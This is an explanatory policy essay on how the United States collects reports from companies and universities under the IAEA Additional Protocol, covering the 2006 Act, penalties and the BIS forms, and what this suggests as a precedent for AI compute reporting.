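# How the United States makes companies report nuclear activities under the Additional Protocol, and what this offers as a precedent for AI

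## The Additional Protocol and the American voluntary offer

Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the United States gives information about its civil nuclear industry to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not turn civil nuclear work into weapons. The United States signed the protocol in 1998 and brought it into force in 2009. Each year the American government sends the IAEA a declaration of civil nuclear activities, including uranium mining and the manufacture of reactor parts. Much of the information belongs to private firms and universities, which are not parties to the agreement, so the government has to collect it from them, remove anything that touches national security, and send the IAEA the rest. People who want governments to know what AI companies are building have a similar problem, because private companies also hold the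 information about large training runs. Any international commitment to share that information would need a similar way for governments to collect it and pass it on. Whether the nuclear system is a good model depends on who must report, how much the government may withhold, and why the United States joined when it had no duty to.

### Safeguards, and what they missed in Iraq

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970, divides its members into two classes. The five nuclear-weapon states (the United States, Russia, China, France and the United Kingdom) may keep their weapons but may not pass them on or help others get them. All other members give up nuclear weapons and accept IAEA safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. Safeguards are the IAEA's system of declarations, accounting and inspection.

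The core of safeguards is bookkeeping. A state tells the IAEA how much uranium and plutonium it holds, in what form and where, and updates the figures as material moves. If a plant's books show 100 kilograms coming in and 90 going out, inspectors expect to find 10 kilograms on the premises. They review the records, take their own measurements, and use seals and surveillance equipment to keep track of the material between visits. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American civil nuclear plants, lists much the same methods in *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement*.

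Accounting of this kind can reveal that material is missing only if the material was recorded in the first place. According to the University of Melbourne's *Fixing the blind spot in nuclear inspections* (2022), negotiators in the early 1970s rejected a South African proposal to limit safeguards to declared material, because a cheat would simply not declare it. Over the next two decades, inspectors nevertheless came to follow roughly that practice. They checked whether declarations were correct but not whether they were complete, and the rules of the time kept them from using even press reports in their assessments.

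Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while it was a treaty member under safeguards. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program* (1992), Davis and Kay drew on their work in the inspection teams that entered the country after the 1991 Gulf War. They estimated the programme's value at perhaps $5 to $10 billion and its staff at 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. From 1982, Iraqi scientists at the Tuwaitha research centre worked on separating uranium isotopes with electromagnets, a method from the wartime Manhattan Project that Western experts had largely dismissed. IAEA inspectors were visiting two reactors on the same site during this time, but they did not look into the other buildings because safeguards covered only declared material. The IAEA had the authority to demand a special inspection but had never used it.

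Baute (2004), who headed the IAEA's Iraq office, argued in *Timeline Iraq* that the powers the agency gained later would have stopped most of the work in Tuwaitha's undeclared buildings. That is believable, since inspectors were already visiting Tuwaitha. It is less obvious for the enrichment plant at Tarmiya, 45 kilometres north of Baghdad, because the IAEA would first have needed a reason to look there.

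### What the Model Additional Protocol added

The remedy was the IAEA's *Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* (1997), or Model Additional Protocol, a standard text that the agency's Board of Governors approved in May 1997. A state attaches its own version to its existing safeguards agreement. It must then give the IAEA more information and let inspectors into more places.

The new information is mostly about the industry around nuclear material. A state must describe every building on the site of a nuclear facility and supply a map, which addresses the gap at Tuwaitha. It must give the location and capacity of uranium mines, and report any stock of raw uranium above ten metric tons at a single location. It must also declare factories that make certain specialised goods, such as centrifuge rotor tubes, describe the scale of their operations, and give its plans for its fuel cycle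 over the next ten years. The first declaration is due within 180 days of the protocol's entry into force, and updates are due by 15 May each year.

Reports on exports of listed equipment are due more often, every quarter. The IAEA can check these reports by asking the importing country to confirm that the goods arrived. A government that wanted to hide a purchase would therefore need the exporting country's government to leave it unreported too.

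The Model Additional Protocol requires a state to declare fuel-cycle research that uses no nuclear material if the state funds, authorises or controls the work, or has someone carry it out on its behalf. For other private research, the duty covers only some sensitive subjects, chiefly enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, and the state need only make "every reasonable effort" to provide the information. This wording allows for governments that have no power to compel a private laboratory to disclose its research.

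Inspectors' visits under these rules are called complementary access. They are not routine inspections, and the text forbids the IAEA to verify declarations "mechanistically or systematically". On the site of a nuclear facility, or at a declared mine, inspectors may choose places to visit to check that nothing undeclared is going on. They may visit a factory or laboratory elsewhere only to resolve a question or an inconsistency, and the IAEA must normally let the government explain before requesting access. The IAEA must give at least 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice when inspectors are already on a nuclear site for another purpose. Inspectors can look around, take environmental samples that may carry traces of nuclear material, use radiation detectors and, at a factory, examine relevant production and shipping records. The host government may ask for managed access, such as covering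 equipment or removing papers, as long as inspectors can still answer the question that brought them.

### Why the United States offered safeguards it did not owe

As a nuclear-weapon state, the United States is not obliged to do any of this for the IAEA. Its reasons for taking part go back to a trade dispute in 1967. According to the history of the *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency* by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected to a draft treaty that put safeguards on them but not on the nuclear powers. Foreign inspectors would interrupt production and read records at a Japanese fuel plant, but not at its American competitor. Von Baeckmann, in *IAEA safeguards in nuclear-weapon States* (1988), adds that these countries feared the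 extra expense, industrial espionage and the exposure of confidential contracts.

Diplomats tried to write safeguards for the nuclear powers into the Non-Proliferation Treaty and failed. By late 1967 the dispute had become a serious obstacle to the treaty. On 2 December, President Lyndon Johnson gave a speech for the 25th anniversary of the first sustained fission reaction. He announced that once safeguards applied under the treaty, the United States would open all its nuclear activities to them, "excluding only those with direct national security significance". The British government made a similar offer two days later.

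This is the voluntary offer, and it seems to have worked. The countries that Johnson was trying to win over acknowledged its influence. The State Department's bureau cites public statements by West Germany and Japan, and von Baeckmann cites a declaration that West Germany made when it signed the treaty. These countries had complained of unfair competition. Nobody was asking the United States to prove that it had no weapons programme, since everyone knew that it had one.

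### The 1980 agreement in practice

A formal agreement brought the offer into force only on 9 December 1980. According to its preamble, the offer was meant to encourage other countries to join the treaty by showing that they "would not be placed at a commercial disadvantage". The United States gave the IAEA a list of more than 200 eligible facilities. It alone decides what goes on the list, and it can remove a facility if the work there comes to have direct national security significance. The IAEA chooses which listed facilities to safeguard, and it may choose none. The United States can also withdraw nuclear material from safeguards after giving notice, which would defeat the purpose of safeguards in a country that had renounced nuclear weapons.

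The IAEA was never likely to inspect every eligible American and British facility. While the agency was working out its new safeguards system in 1970 and 1971, governments realised that there would be as many of these facilities as in all the non-nuclear-weapon states together, so inspecting them all would double its safeguards budget. Australia proposed full inspections only for plants of advanced design or plants sensitive in international competition, and West Germany, Japan and Italy agreed. Choosing plants by commercial sensitivity makes sense for a promise about fair competition, because it sends inspectors to the plants whose exemption foreign rivals would resent most, though a body looking for diverted plutonium would be unlikely to choose them this way.

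The IAEA began inspections in 1981 at two power reactors and a plant that made reactor fuel. Until 1988 it switched to different facilities about every two years, which helped to spread the burden among competing American firms. It asked some other fuel plants only for design information and accounts. Between 1983 and 1985 inspectors also went to a government centrifuge enrichment plant at Portsmouth, where they could occasionally enter the machine halls unannounced. The scale was still small. By von Baeckmann's figures, the IAEA spent about 900 person-days in 1986 on inspections in the United States, the United Kingdom, France and the Soviet Union combined, against about 7,400 in non-nuclear-weapon states.

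Later counts also show that few facilities were inspected. About eighteen American facilities had come under inspection or monitoring since 1981, according to the preamble to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Additional Protocol Regulations* (2008). In 2020, the NRC reported that more than 250 of the plants it licenses had been listed over the years and twelve had been inspected. So for most American companies on the list, the offer's burdens remained theoretical.

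*LBJ's Safeguards Legacy* (Hibbs, 2013) attributes this mainly to money. Safeguards are expensive, and the IAEA learns almost nothing from checking one more reactor in a country that openly has nuclear weapons. Under Mohamed ElBaradei, who headed the agency for twelve years until 2009, it would add inspections in nuclear-weapon states only for a specific benefit or if a member state paid. In 1996, Brookhaven National Laboratory estimated that thorough inspection of the five nuclear-weapon states plus India, Pakistan and Israel would take 35,000 person-days a year, when the IAEA's total requirement was 8,200. Some governments have still kept pressing for wider coverage on grounds of equity. Hibbs describes one member of the IAEA's board doing so in June 2013, particularly for enrichment and reprocessing plants.

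### What the United States accepted in 1998

After Iraq, the United States was the strongest advocate of the new rules, and many non-nuclear-weapon states urged it to accept them too, as they had in the bargaining of 1967. The Model Additional Protocol let each nuclear-weapon state choose the measures it thought useful. The United States accepted all of them when it signed on 12 June 1998, but added a national security exclusion, which lets it withhold information and access that would expose activities of direct national security significance to the IAEA. Apart from that exclusion and a matching right to managed access, the American text is identical to the model, as the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations noted in its report on the protocol (2004).

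The executive branch explained its motive in two letters to the Senate, both included in the U.S. Senate's *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2002). President George W. Bush wrote that the United States wanted to show again that the rules put no country at a commercial disadvantage. Secretary of State Colin Powell wrote that a strong Model Additional Protocol had been "critically dependent" on American acceptance, and that 61 states had signed their own protocols by March 2002. He also mentioned the more practical aim of letting the IAEA use American information and access to develop techniques for finding undeclared work elsewhere. The administration was asking for votes, so it had good reason to stress its influence abroad, and the Senate committee later repeated Powell's claim nearly word for word without adding evidence. The letters are therefore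 good evidence of what Washington intended but weaker evidence that the example worked.

The plan was not meant to check on the United States itself. The committee wrote that there is "little" for the IAEA to discover there because the country is entitled to make nuclear weapons. It also noted that every IAEA inspection in the United States since 1993 had taken place at the US government's request, to cover material that the military no longer needed. If inspectors found a secret enrichment plant in Germany, they would have strong grounds to suspect a forbidden weapons programme. The same find in the United States might mean a faulty declaration, or a plant that the government had lawfully excluded, but it would not reveal a banned bomb in either case. This limits the comparison with AI, because governments may want AI declarations most from rivals they distrust, and nobody has ever had to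 rely on the American nuclear declarations in that way.

### From a company's report to the American declaration

An example still has to be a real one, and for that the government needed facts it did not have. The Additional Protocol binds the United States, not the companies. The duty on companies comes from an Act of 2006 and from regulations that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, issued on 31 October 2008; the protocol entered into force on 6 January 2009. For a company that makes zirconium tubes, the casing for reactor fuel, the yearly chain looks like this:

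> Tube maker → report, due 31 January → BIS → review by federal agencies and Congress → United States declaration, due 15 May → IAEA

A *report* is what the company sends to its own government. The tube maker gives its name and location, a short description of its operations and an estimate of its annual production. BIS uses check-box forms where it can, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Overview of the U.S. Additional Protocol* (2008), and a company with nothing new to report can file a "no changes" report. The United States government compiles the reports into a *declaration* and sends it to Vienna. Official documents don't always keep to this distinction. The NRC's *Additional Protocol to the U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* uses "declarations" for what companies submit to the American government.

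The company's report can differ from the declaration the United States government sends to the IAEA, because the government reviews the information for security first. The IAEA does not receive anything the reviewers remove. In a letter to Congress that updated the list of places declared in 2009, President Obama certified that every agency with a national security interest in a listed place had examined it. If IAEA officials want to know more about the tube maker's output, they ask the government, and BIS then requires a supplementary report from the company.

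## The 2006 Act and the duty it places on companies and universities

The United States signed the Additional Protocol in June 1998, but signing did not require American companies to report anything. Under Article 17, the protocol would enter into force only when the United States notified the IAEA in writing that it had met its own statutory and constitutional requirements. The protocol binds only the government, so fining a company for withholding information would also require a statute, which Congress had not passed.

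In the preamble to the Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security lists five requirements: the Senate's consent, an implementing Act, an executive order, regulations from four agencies, and the President's certification on conditions the Senate had attached. Meeting them took ten and a half years.

| Step | Date | Approximate time since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | 12 June 1998 | |
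| President sends the protocol to the Senate | 9 May 2002 | 3 years 11 months |
| Senate consents, with conditions | 31 March 2004 | 1 year 11 months |
| The Act becomes law | 18 December 2006 | 2 years 9 months |
| Executive Order 13458 | 4 February 2008 | 1 year 2 months |
| BIS issues the Regulations | 31 October 2008 | 9 months |
| President certifies and signs the ratification | 30 December 2008 | 2 months |
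| Entry into force | 6 January 2009 | 1 week |

### Why it took ten years

The longest wait came before the Senate had anything to vote on. The Additional Protocol was the first arms control treaty that the Bush administration had sent to the Senate, according to the Arms Control Association's *Bush Urges Senate Approval of IAEA Protocol*. The Defense and Energy Departments had begun preparing earlier, assessing ten Energy Department facilities in 1999 and 2000 to see what inspectors might learn there. But according to the Senate Committee on Foreign Relations' *The Protocol to the Agreement of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (2004), the assessments relied on preliminary assumptions that no longer held by 2004, so the departments had to revisit the work.

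The committee approved the protocol by 19 votes to none. The U.S. Senate then passed a resolution with two conditions and eight understandings. The conditions barred the President from ratifying until he had certified that certain safeguards for military secrets would be ready within 180 days. These safeguards were rules for the national security exclusion and for managed access, security training, and new assessments of sensitive sites.

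The committee accepted a promise that the work would be finished later. The agencies could not complete their rules until the Senate had consented and Congress had passed an Act, and the Defense Department wanted an Act and clearer guidance before it updated its assessments.

In *U.S. Ratifies Additional Protocol* (Arms Control Association), Crail links the gap of more than four years between consent and ratification to the certification condition and the rules that several agencies had to write. That explains the later part of the delay, but more than half of the gap had passed before the Act became law. The agencies then needed another two years.

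The last steps took about six months. BIS published draft regulations in July 2008, received comments from one respondent and issued the final version three months later. According to World Nuclear News' *US Additional Protocol enters into force*, President Bush sent Congress the certification and signed the ratification on 30 December. The American ambassador handed the notification to the head of the IAEA in Vienna on 6 January 2009. The IAEA's *US Additional Protocol Enters into Force* confirms that the protocol took effect that day.

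By then companies had been required to report for two months, because their duty did not depend on the protocol being in force. The Regulations took effect on the day BIS issued them, and the first reports were due on 1 December 2008, five weeks before the United States had any obligations to the IAEA under the protocol.

### How the measure joined the India bill

The administration sent the Senate a draft of the implementing law in November 2003. Richard Lugar, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, introduced it the next month as S. 1987, but it did not become law. On 3 April 2006 he brought a new bill from the committee, S. 2489, the U.S. Senate's *U.S. Additional Protocol Implementation Act* (2006). It dealt only with the Additional Protocol, and its definitions, grant of power to the President and rules on access were nearly the same as those Congress eventually passed.

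Less than four months later, the committee put the same subject into a different bill. S. 3709, the U.S. Senate's *To exempt from certain requirements of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954* (2006), combined it with an exemption for nuclear exports to India. India had never joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the administration needed Congress to relax several legal requirements before American companies could trade with India's civil nuclear industry. The House passed its own India bill in late July. The Senate's version included the Additional Protocol measure as Title II, and the negotiators who reconciled the two bills kept it (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The Senate approved the combined bill by unanimous consent early on 9 December (Congressional Research Service, 2008), and Bush signed it nine days later.

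The committee probably joined the two measures because the India bill was advancing and S. 2489 was not. The subjects also overlapped, since Title I let the President exempt India only after determining, among other things, that India and the IAEA were making substantial progress towards an Additional Protocol for India. Asking that of India would have been awkward while the American protocol, already eight years old, had no implementing law. The duty on American companies therefore became law as part of a bill that was mainly about trade with India.

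### What the Act requires, and of whom

The Act is Title II of the U.S. Congress' *Henry J. Hyde United States-India Peaceful Atomic Energy Cooperation Act of 2006* (2006). It authorises the President to carry out the protocol and requires an executive order naming the agencies that write and enforce the regulations. The regulations, rather than the Act, specify what a company must report, and the Act makes it an offence to wilfully withhold a required report.

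This arrangement lets the list change without a new statute. The protocol's annexes define the manufacturing activities and equipment that it covers. The IAEA's Board of Governors can amend the annexes on expert advice, and the amendments take effect four months later. BIS can then revise its regulations to match. An AI law could likewise let regulators set a threshold for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model), since a number in a statute may soon be out of date. However, BIS wrote that the protocol limits its discretion, and that it tried to collect only what the United States must declare.

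The Act's definition of "person" covers individuals, companies, partnerships, trusts, public and private institutions, states and their subdivisions, foreign governments and any "other entity located in the United States". There is no exemption for small businesses or non-profit bodies. Whether an organisation must report depends on its activities, whatever its legal form. The Act applies to both state and private universities, and to a foreign company's American factory. BIS expected colleges and universities to be among the main groups affected.

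Such a person commits an offence by wilfully failing or refusing to:

- submit a report or other information that the regulations require
- keep the required records, or let the government see and copy them
- permit an authorised complementary access visit, although an owner may withhold consent and leave the government to seek a warrant

Wilfully disrupting or delaying an authorised visit is also an offence.

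### Penalties and how the government imposes them

The statute sets a maximum civil penalty of $25,000 for each violation. The eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists the inflation-adjusted maximum as $39,106. That figure dates from 2025 and still applies because a government shutdown prevented statisticians from producing the price data needed to update it, according to *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*, a memorandum from OMB, the White House budget office.

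The Act counts each day that a company blocks an authorised visit as a separate violation, but it has no such rule for withheld reports. At the current maximum, a company that blocked a visit for ten days could owe $391,060, while one that withheld a single report for ten months could owe $39,106. The smaller sum might trouble a small laboratory but would matter little to a large manufacturer. The criminal penalty is the more serious threat, because a court can impose a fine, up to five years' imprisonment, or both, in addition to or instead of the civil penalty.

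If BIS investigates the tube maker and concludes that the company deliberately withheld its report, BIS first sends a letter of intent to charge, which gives the company a set period to discuss a settlement. If the company does not respond, BIS can issue a Notice of Violation and Assessment, a formal complaint that sets out the alleged facts, the rules at issue and the maximum penalty. The company has 15 business days to request a hearing and must answer the allegations within 30 calendar days of that request. Any allegation it does not deny counts as admitted. If it neither requests a hearing nor answers, the Secretary of Commerce or another designated official signs a final order.

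At a hearing, an administrative law judge decides whether the violation more likely than not happened. If so, the judge sets a penalty after considering factors such as the company's ability to pay, its past violations and whether it has an internal compliance programme. This decision is a recommendation that becomes final unless the head of the agency changes or cancels it within 60 days. The company then has 30 days to petition a federal court of appeals. If it neither petitions nor pays, the government can sue in a district court, which may not reconsider whether the order was justified.

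### What "wilfully" leaves unpunished

The civil and criminal penalties apply only to wilful conduct, a term the Act does not define. In American law it usually means at least that someone acted deliberately, and in criminal cases often that they knew the conduct was unlawful. A tube maker that forgot the January deadline has probably committed no offence, and neither has a university whose physicists never learned that their privately funded research on uranium enrichment was reportable.

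The university poses the more serious problem for the completeness of the American declaration. BIS may notice when a company that reported last year stops reporting, but it has no earlier report from a laboratory it has never heard of. BIS can reduce the problem by writing to organisations that it believes the Regulations cover, though it has to identify them first. An organisation that receives such a letter must reply within 30 days and can hardly claim that it didn't know about the Regulations. BIS planned on about 25 of these requests a year.

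A separate clause of the Act lets agencies ask a federal district court to compel any action that the Act or the protocol requires. The clause does not mention wilfulness, so the government can probably force a careless company to file an overdue report, even though it cannot fine the company for carelessness. The Regulations also require a company that discovers an error in its latest report to correct it within 30 days. An honest mistake becomes punishable if the company finds it and deliberately leaves it uncorrected.

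This leniency suits the American declaration, whose main purpose is to set an example. The government wants complete forms, and companies may admit mistakes more readily if doing so does not expose them to a fine. The same leniency would suit an AI reporting system less well if its purpose were to reveal dangerous projects. Under the same wording, a developer that failed to report a model because it carelessly underestimated its training compute would owe no penalty. A developer that underestimated on purpose could claim to have been careless, and the government would have to prove otherwise.

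### Which agency collects what

The Act left the President to divide the work among agencies. Bush's Executive Order 13458, reprinted in the U.S. Code's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty—United States Additional Protocol Implementation*, directed the Departments of State, Defense, Commerce and Energy, the Attorney General and the NRC each to issue whatever rules they needed. The order does not name a lead agency for collecting reports.

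The agencies divide the work along existing lines of authority. The NRC collects information from the companies and institutions it licenses, such as power reactor operators. BIS collects it from other private industry and universities, including the tube maker, unless they hold a licence from a state that regulates nuclear material by agreement with the NRC. The Energy and Defense Departments have their own rules for government locations. Energy has civil research to declare, while Defense is mostly concerned with protecting secrets. Mark Esper, then a Defense Department official, told the Senate committee that his department expected to use managed access only at places that Energy declared and where Defense also had interests.

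A presidential directive issued on the same day as the executive order, NSPD-57, put the Commerce Department in charge of collecting and combining everything the government receives for the declaration. The United States owes the IAEA a single declaration by a single date. If several agencies sent their own papers to Vienna, an activity could more easily appear twice or be left out. BIS and the NRC therefore use matching sets of forms, and both sets go through BIS.

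The agency that compiles the declaration is not always the one that can judge whether an entry is right, as the handling of exports shows. BIS's draft regulations of July 2008 would have required companies to report exports of specialised nuclear equipment. The only commenter feared that such reports might reveal the internal components of enrichment machines. BIS replied that the NRC had authority over these exports and dropped the requirement from its own regulations. Companies still send the export reports to BIS, which processes them but does not review their substance.

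### The chemical weapons and British Acts

Commerce had a model for this work in the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which requires chemical companies to report to the government and admit international inspectors. BIS administers that Act for industry, and the Department of State also has regulations under it. The chemical Act's maximum civil penalties are currently $48,119 for refusing an inspection and $9,624 for failing to report or keep records, according to the eCFR. The nuclear Act has a single maximum, about four times the chemical Act's maximum for failing to report.

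The two Acts implement different kinds of commitment. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons for every member, including the United States, so the companies' reports help other countries check that the United States is complying. The timing also differed. The United States joined the convention in April 1997, but Congress did not pass the Act that implemented it until October 1998. In between, the government owed declarations about private chemical plants, but no statute compelled the plants to supply the information. The United States avoided this problem with the Additional Protocol by completing its domestic law first, but other countries waited more than ten years for the protocol to take effect.

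Britain legislated much faster than the United States. It signed its own additional protocol in September 1998, and the Nuclear Safeguards Act 2000 became law twenty months later, although it did not come into force until 2004. The British Act has only twelve sections. Like the American one, it gives the government power to obtain information and gives IAEA inspectors rights of access. It also covers two matters that the American Act leaves to other means. One section deals with identifying people who hold relevant information, which is the difficulty BIS faces with an unknown laboratory. Another deals with false or misleading information. The American Act has no separate offence for this, though general federal law already makes it a crime to lie knowingly to the government. Britain's speed suggests that the gap of eight and a half years between the American signature and the American Act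 was due more to politics and procedure in Washington than to the difficulty of writing such a law.

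## Which activities must be reported, and how

The Act punishes anyone who wilfully withholds a required report, but the Regulations set out which companies must report. They cover three classes of civil work: research and development that uses no nuclear material, the manufacture of listed equipment and materials, and uranium hard-rock mining. BIS defined these classes in 2008, and the wording has not changed in the eCFR's *Reporting requirements*, current to 7 August 2026.

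Nuclear material here broadly means uranium, thorium and plutonium, but not ore, so even a uranium mine counts as a place without nuclear material. A company that handles nuclear material generally needs a licence and reports under the NRC's rules instead.

### Who reports to BIS

The Regulations apply to every person and location in the United States, except locations under the authority of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and those of the Energy, Defense and State Departments and the CIA. The NRC's rules cover companies that already have a licence and, according to the NRC's *Scope*, anyone who has applied to build a nuclear facility.

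A government location is one that an agency owns or leases and also operates, either with its own staff or through a contractor. A company that runs a national laboratory for the Energy Department is therefore at a government location and follows the Department's rules. A company that rents a building from the Department and decides for itself what to do there reports to BIS.

A mistake about this boundary would probably do little harm, because BIS receives the forms either way and the company ticks a box on them if the location has an NRC licence. The owner, operator or a senior manager of each location is responsible for its report, so a company with three plants files three sets of forms.

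### Listed manufacturing

The manufacturing list has fifteen entries. Seven cover equipment for enriching uranium, such as gas centrifuges and laser systems. Four cover parts or materials for reactors, and four cover equipment for storing, handling or reprocessing spent fuel. A company that makes any of these for civil use must report it, whoever pays for the work.

Most of the entries have technical definitions. The Bureau of Industry and Security specifies these four, among others, in the 2008 Regulations:

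- Centrifuge rotor tubes are cylinders 75 to 400 millimetres across, with walls no thicker than 12 millimetres, made of a material that is very strong for its weight.
- Nuclear-grade graphite has a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre and impurities equivalent to less than 5 parts per million of boron, which absorbs neutrons.
- Zirconium tubes count if they are specially designed or prepared for a reactor, contain less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium, and exceed 500 kilograms in any twelve months.
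- Hot cells, which are shielded chambers for handling radioactive objects by remote control, count from a volume of 6 cubic metres, with shielding equivalent to at least half a metre of dense concrete.

Only some products have a minimum quantity for reporting. A company that makes even a small batch of nuclear-grade graphite must report it, because the Regulations set the 30-metric-ton minimum in the import list, not in the definition for manufacturers.

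An engineer can answer most questions about whether a product is on this list by measuring it, much as an AI developer could compare a model's training compute with a threshold. But reporting also depends on the product's purpose, which can't be measured. For example, chemical plants also use zirconium tubes because they resist corrosion, and a manufacturer that supplies only those plants doesn't have to report making them.

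### Uranium hard-rock mining

A hard-rock mine is one where workers extract uranium in solid form, or in liquid form if there are workers underground. This definition excludes in-situ leaching, in which a company dissolves the uranium below ground and pumps the solution to the surface. In-situ leaching operations and mills that concentrate uranium chemically report on a different form under the NRC's rules. But BIS's class includes plants that concentrate ore physically (beneficiation).

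A mine's owner must report while the mine is operating or suspended, meaning that production has stopped but the mine could still run. When a mine can no longer operate, it is classed as closed down, and the owner reports the closure once. If the owner reopens the mine, the duty to report starts again.

### Research with and without government involvement

Research is the hardest class to define, because a project has no dimensions to measure and may not yet have a product. The Regulations cover work "specifically related to any process or system development aspect" of seven stages in the nuclear fuel cycle:

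- conversion, which changes the chemical form of nuclear material
- enrichment, which raises the proportion of the uranium isotope that sustains a chain reaction most easily
- fuel fabrication
- reactors
- critical facilities, which are experimental assemblies that sustain a chain reaction at very low power
- reprocessing, which separates plutonium and uranium from spent fuel
- processing of intermediate or high-level waste that contains plutonium, highly enriched uranium or uranium-233

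Waste processing counts only if it separates elements from one another. Repackaging the waste for storage does not.

Which of these stages the reporting duty covers depends on the government's role in the research. If the federal government funds, specifically authorises or controls the research, or has someone carry it out on its behalf, the duty covers all seven stages. For all other research, it covers only enrichment, reprocessing and the specified waste processing, so a company using its own money does not have to report research on conversion, fuel fabrication, reactors or critical facilities.

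The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Summary of Additional Protocol Declaration and Complementary Access Provisions* (2008) labels the two kinds of research "publicly funded" and "privately funded". The labels are handy, but "publicly funded" is slightly too narrow, because the wider duty also applies when a company pays for a project that a federal agency controls.

The exemptions, which apply no matter who funds the work, cover theoretical and basic scientific research; medical, agricultural and hydrological applications; industrial uses of radioisotopes; studies of health and environmental effects; and improved maintenance. Research on how to operate fuel-cycle equipment safely is not exempt.

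This split follows the protocol. In the preamble to the Regulations, the Bureau of Industry and Security traces the wider duty to Article 2.a(i), which requires the United States to give the IAEA the information, and the narrower duty to Article 2.b(i), which requires the country only to make every reasonable effort to do so.

American law does not make this allowance for laboratories. The Regulations use the word "must" for both kinds of research, and the Act's penalties for wilfully withholding a report apply equally to both. A university with a private enrichment project therefore has a stricter duty to report it to the government than the government has to report it to the IAEA. The United States keeps its promise if officials make a reasonable effort and still miss the project, but the university commits an offence if it knows about its duty and deliberately stays silent.

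The protocol's choice of what to cover makes some sense. A government can easily find out about research that it funds or controls. Private research is harder to find, so there the protocol concentrates on techniques that yield material for a bomb. Leaving out private reactor research is defensible because the plutonium in spent fuel can't be used in a weapon until someone separates it, and research on separating it is reportable. The results can still be odd, since two teams could design nearly identical reactors and only the one with a federal grant would appear in the declaration. A similar rule for AI would miss most of the leading developers' research, because they fund it themselves.

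### Five cases

Suppose a university uses a donor's money to test a laser method for enriching uranium, and for safety the physicists practise on a surrogate element in place of uranium. The project is reportable because it uses no nuclear material, as BIS's definition requires, and its purpose is to develop an enrichment process, one of the three reportable subjects for private research. The university files Form AP-4 and ticks the box for laser enrichment. The project would be exempt if the physicists were separating isotopes for medical use. If they switched to uranium, the project would no longer fit BIS's definition, and they would need to check the NRC's rules.

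A federally funded study of a reactor component is also reportable, on Form AP-3, because reactors are among the seven stages and the government is paying. The Regulations set no minimum share of federal money. The subject of the study still matters, and a single grant could easily pay for both reportable and exempt work. Researchers studying how a coolant pump can fail without endangering the reactor must report because their subject is safe operation, while those looking for a cheaper way to service the same pump can probably rely on the exemption for improved maintenance.

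A start-up that designs a reactor with its investors' money has no research to report to BIS unless it accepts an Energy Department grant for the design or begins to develop its own method of reprocessing the fuel. Once it applies to the NRC for permission to build, it also comes under the NRC's rules, although the joint form for private research covers the same short list of subjects. The Regulations do not define "specifically authorized", so it is unclear whether a government permit for a particular test would turn the start-up's private research into research with government involvement.

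The zirconium tube maker is the simplest case. It files Form AP-5 if its tubes are for reactors and meet the limits on hafnium and quantity, regardless of whether it receives government funding and even though it has never handled uranium. A smaller company that made 400 kilograms of the same tubes in a year would not meet the definition.

Theoretical research is exempt, so a physicist who calculates how atoms absorb laser light has nothing to report, even if the result might one day help someone enrich uranium. But the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Report Handbook for Locations* treats computer modelling as reportable if it applies theoretical knowledge to the nuclear fuel cycle. Both research forms include a box marked "Theoretical Analysis" for the project's stage of development. If the physicist goes on to model how much uranium a particular laser system could enrich, the work is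 probably reportable, though nobody has built anything.

### Asking BIS for an answer

A company that can't tell whether its work is reportable can ask BIS for an *activity determination*. It sends BIS its name, address and contact details, and describes the work in enough detail for officials to decide. The eCFR's *Assistance in determining your obligations* requires BIS to reply in writing within ten business days. If the description isn't detailed enough, BIS returns the request and lists what is missing.

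Asking BIS for a determination would suit a reactor start-up with a government permit, or a physicist who has moved from theory to modelling. The rule does not state whether a determination binds BIS later, but a company that described its work honestly and followed the answer would be hard to accuse of wilfully failing to report. The rule sets no fee for a determination. The main drawback for a secretive company is that it must describe its work to the government to learn whether it had to report it.

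A company that is unsure whether it must report an activity can also report it anyway. If BIS finds that the Regulations require none of the information in the report, it does not process the report and explains why to the company. BIS keeps a copy of that explanation but no record of the report.

### A reporting year

Suppose the tube maker began production in March 2025. It did not have to notify BIS before production started or when it did. Its *initial report* was due by 31 January 2026 and consisted of Forms AP-1, AP-2 and AP-5. Every initial report includes AP-1 and AP-2, and the other forms depend on the activity.

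| Form | Who files it | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| AP-1 | Every reporting location | Organisation, contact person, type of report, signed certification |
| AP-2 | Every reporting location | Street address, map coordinates, contacts for IAEA visits |
| AP-3 | Research with federal involvement | Project, fuel-cycle stage, level of development, objective, federal agency, other sponsors |
| AP-4 | Private research on the sensitive subjects | As AP-3, but without the federal agency |
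| AP-5 | Makers of listed items | Activity, building, approximate annual production |
| AP-6 | Hard-rock mines and beneficiation plants | Type of operation, status, capacity, production |

A company official certifies on Form AP-1 that the information is true and complete to the best of his or her knowledge. Form AP-2 requires telephone numbers that a person, not voicemail, will answer at any hour, because the IAEA may give as little as 24 hours' notice of a visit to a factory.

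The entries about the factory itself are brief. The tube maker selects code 8, for zirconium tubes, identifies the building and gives its output for the past year. It can round the figure, as the Bureau of Industry and Security does in its instructions when it rounds 15,782 to 16,000. The company doesn't have to list customers, prices or designs on the form. The IAEA can learn from this entry that the factory exists and roughly how large it is, but it could not use the figure to trace a missing batch of tubes.

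On the research forms, a university must also name the project's other sponsors and collaborators, including foreign ones, and state the stage of the work, such as a feasibility study or a prototype. It then briefly describes the work and its objective. The handbook's example is the design and testing of an oven for nuclear fuel pellets.

After the first report, BIS assigns the location a code, and the company must report again by 31 January each year. It files an *annual update report* on the same forms if something has changed, or a one-page *no changes report* if nothing has. When production ends, the company reports that in one last update and then no longer has to report.

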